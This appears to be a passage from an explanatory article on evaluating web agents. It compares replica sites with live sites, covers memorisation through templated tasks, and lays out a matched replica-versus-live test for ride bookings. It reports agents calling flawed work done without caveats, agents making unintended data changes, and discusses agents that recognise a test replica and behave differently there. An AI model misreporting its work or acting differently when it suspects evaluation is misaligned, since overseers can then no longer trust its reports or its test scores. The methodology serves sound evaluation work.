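The order of the models on the average of the six altered settings was close to their order in the clean setting, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from fifth place to third, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved ahead of GLM-4.6V. In this experiment, scores on the clean sites predicted the models' ranking in the altered settings much better than they predicted the models' scores there.

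The choice of models limits what we can conclude about current agents from either study. WAREX tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-OSS. StressWeb tested newer models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but with different faults, so it doesn't show whether those models would handle WAREX's network errors. An older model, o4-mini, came first in six of StressWeb's seven settings, which suggests that the agent software didn't make full use of the newer models' abilities.

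### Why high and low scores don't reveal the gap

Near-perfect scores on controlled tasks and low scores on live sites may differ for reasons other than realism. The best agents scored 98% on the office tasks from Artificial Analysis, while the best agent in ClawBench's second task set completed 44.6% even under the lenient judge. Yet the office tasks ran in the real Office for the web rather than a replica, with the files in a real OneDrive folder.

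The live benchmark Online-Mind2Web is another warning. Yutori reports that Navigator n1.5 completed 97.3% of its tasks, according to people who checked the attempts.

| | Office tasks | ClawBench, second set | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 98% | 44.6% | 97.3% |
| Agent | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Navigator n1.5 |
| Where it worked | Live Office for the web | 63 live platforms | 136 live websites |
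| Tasks | Edit and save files | Submit orders, bookings and applications | 300 varied tasks |
| Scorer | Code, with partial credit | A request rule and a model judge | People |

None of these tests used a replica, yet the best scores differ by more than 50 points. The tests differ in their models, dates, tasks and scorers, and in how easily the agents could access the sites. Earlier agents ran into bot detection on many Online-Mind2Web tasks. Navigator uses Yutori's own cloud browser, which may get past more of it.

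An agent can score lower on replicas than on live sites. In the WAREX experiments without faults, GPT-4o scored 42.0% on WebVoyager's live sites and 17.0% on REAL's copies. But comparing two unrelated benchmarks reveals little, and WebVoyager's tasks and judge are probably easier, so the gap doesn't show that real sites are easier than replicas.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) suggests another way to tell a site's barriers from an agent's mistakes. It tests online shops rather than agents, running the same task with the same method on each shop. A tester could likewise give one agent the same task on several ride companies' sites. If the agent fails on only one, that site may be the cause.

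A high average score can also hide errors that agents don't report. Looking only at the 400 finished attempts that lost points in the office study, agents reported 349 (87%) as done without mentioning any limitation. For each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. In the ride task, an agent might operate every menu correctly but misread $57 as $51 and tell the passenger the wrong fare without any caveat.

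### Memorised answers

If the XL costs $57 in every attempt, an agent can memorise the answer or the XL's position on the page without learning to compare cars. Its score on the replica would then rise without it getting any better at booking a real Uber.

Dong and colleagues distinguish several ways test material can leak to an agent. Public instructions and reference answers may enter a model's training data, or developers may tune an agent to the benchmark. An agent that can search the web may also find the answers during the attempt. A tester who hosts the site can prevent this search by blocking all other addresses, but that doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

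A better protection is to change the answer. Wu and colleagues built their tests from templates, with different wordings, values and starting data for each attempt. Their 416 templates produce more than 27,000 distinct tasks, and they use separate templates for training and testing. A ride template could vary the addresses, the time, the number of passengers and the fares:

| Version | Passengers | XL | Black SUV | Correct answer |
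|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | $57 | $98 | XL, $57 |
| New fare | 5 | $63 | $98 | XL, $63 |
| Expensive XL | 5 | $110 | $98 | Black SUV, $98 |
| Fewer passengers | 4 | $57 | $98 | X, $38 |

An agent that has memorised "XL, $57" fails the last three versions. If an agent passes the original much more often than new versions of similar difficulty, memorisation is a likely explanation. The tester should also move the scheduling menu or replace the date picker, as Emelyanov and colleagues did, because an agent can memorise a page's layout as well as its data.

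Memorised answers are less useful on live sites, since yesterday's fare is often wrong today. But an agent can still memorise the layout of a popular website. That knowledge would help on the live site until the company redesigned it, so familiarity with a site doesn't always make a score misleading.

### Whether the agent notices the replica

An agent could recognise that Udriver is a replica from its name, web address or a calendar fixed on a past date. It might then take risks that it would avoid on Uber, or be especially careful because it suspects a test. In either case, its score on Udriver would be a poor predictor of its performance on Uber.

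The comparisons of flights and phone apps measured whether agents succeeded, but not whether they recognized the copies. The similar scores make it less likely that recognition has a large effect on ordinary searches. They are weaker evidence about purchases, where an agent that knows no real money is at stake has more reason to behave differently.

A tester can look for the effect by changing only the clues. One version of the replica has an ordinary address, an invented but plausible brand and today's date. The other has "test" in its address and a date in 2024. If the agent checks the fare before requesting the ride in 90% of attempts on the first version and 60% on the second, it is responding to the clues. The request should give the full date, because otherwise the old calendar could confuse the agent even if it doesn't suspect a test. Messages from the agent that mention a test are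 supporting evidence, but it may notice the clues without mentioning them.

### What replicas can test that live sites can't

Besides predicting an agent's everyday success rate, testers can use a replica to study rare faults. If one live booking in a hundred failed after the agent pressed the button, testers would need about 5,000 attempts and more than $280,000 of rides to see 50 failures. With Udriver's booking error, they can see 50 failures in 50 attempts.

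The effects of changes to a website are just as hard to study on the live site. *TimeWarp* points out that these changes usually happen over long periods, during which the site's data changes too, so a tester can't tell which change made an agent do worse. *WebPageBench* avoids this by changing only the page.

A proxy like WAREX's can add some faults to a live site, but it is risky when the agent is making a purchase. If the proxy passes the booking request to Uber and then replaces the reply with an error page, the agent sees a failure although the passenger has a ride. If the agent then pressed the button again, it would order a second car. On a replica, the same fault is an excellent test of whether the agent checks the list of upcoming trips before trying again.

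Replicas also let the tester see damage outside the task. On a real phone, nobody could read every app's data to find it. In MobileGym, which compares all the stored data before and after each attempt, nine agents made unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of attempts. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, even though it completed 45.7% of the tasks, far more than the smaller models.

If an agent can't recover from a booking error on a replica, that is good evidence of a fault that needs fixing, even if nobody knows how often the error occurs on Uber. Recovering from every error on the replica is weaker evidence that the agent will work on the live site, because it may meet errors there that the tester didn't think of.

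### A matched test for the ride request

To measure transfer for ride bookings, a tester would need to run the same agent on a replica and on the live site it copies, under conditions as similar as possible. The live test would need permission from the ride company, a reliable interceptor and a payment card that can't be charged.

1. **Write 100 requests.** They vary the addresses, the time and the number of passengers.
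2. **Copy the options.** Before each live attempt, a script saves the list of cars, seats and fares. The replica loads the same list, so the correct car is the same on both sites unless the live fares change in between.
3. **Match the agent's conditions.** The model, software, browser, account settings and limits stay the same. The step limit should be generous, because the live site may take more steps. Half of the pairs start with the replica and half with the live site.
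4. **Stop at the same point.** Both attempts end when the agent sends the booking request. Double bookings and the fare report need separate tests on the replica.
5. **Score them the same way.** The harness converts both captured requests to one format. People then judge a sample from the converted requests and price lists, without knowing which site each came from.
6. **Record the blocks.** The tester uses the runs by a person and by a fixed script to separate access problems from the agent's mistakes.

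Suppose one agent gets these results on the 100 pairs:

| | Passes on the live site | Fails on the live site |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the replica** | 60 | 20 |
| **Fails on the replica** | 5 | 15 |

The success rate is 80% on the replica and 65% on the live site. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 24 points, so the replica overstates this agent's performance, though perhaps only slightly.

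The table also shows that a request's result on the replica helps predict its live result. When run live, the agent passed 75% of the requests it had passed on the replica, but only 25% of those it had failed there. If the replica result did not help predict the live one, both figures would be close to 65%.

The tester should then read the 20 attempts that passed only on the replica. Suppose bot detection stopped eight, a pop-up stopped six and a fare change misled the other six. Improving the replica's ride form would not help predict the eight blocks, because they concern access to the real site. But the tester can add the pop-up and the changing fare to the replica, then run the agent on both sites again with new requests. If the two pass rates are closer with blocked attempts excluded, the missing features probably caused much of the original gap.

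A tester can measure the difference in success rates between the copy and the real site with one agent, but should use at least six agents of varying ability to check whether they rank in the same order on both. The agents need to take turns on the real site over several days, because with 600 attempts in one afternoon, the results would probably depend more on the company's bot detection than on the agents' ability.
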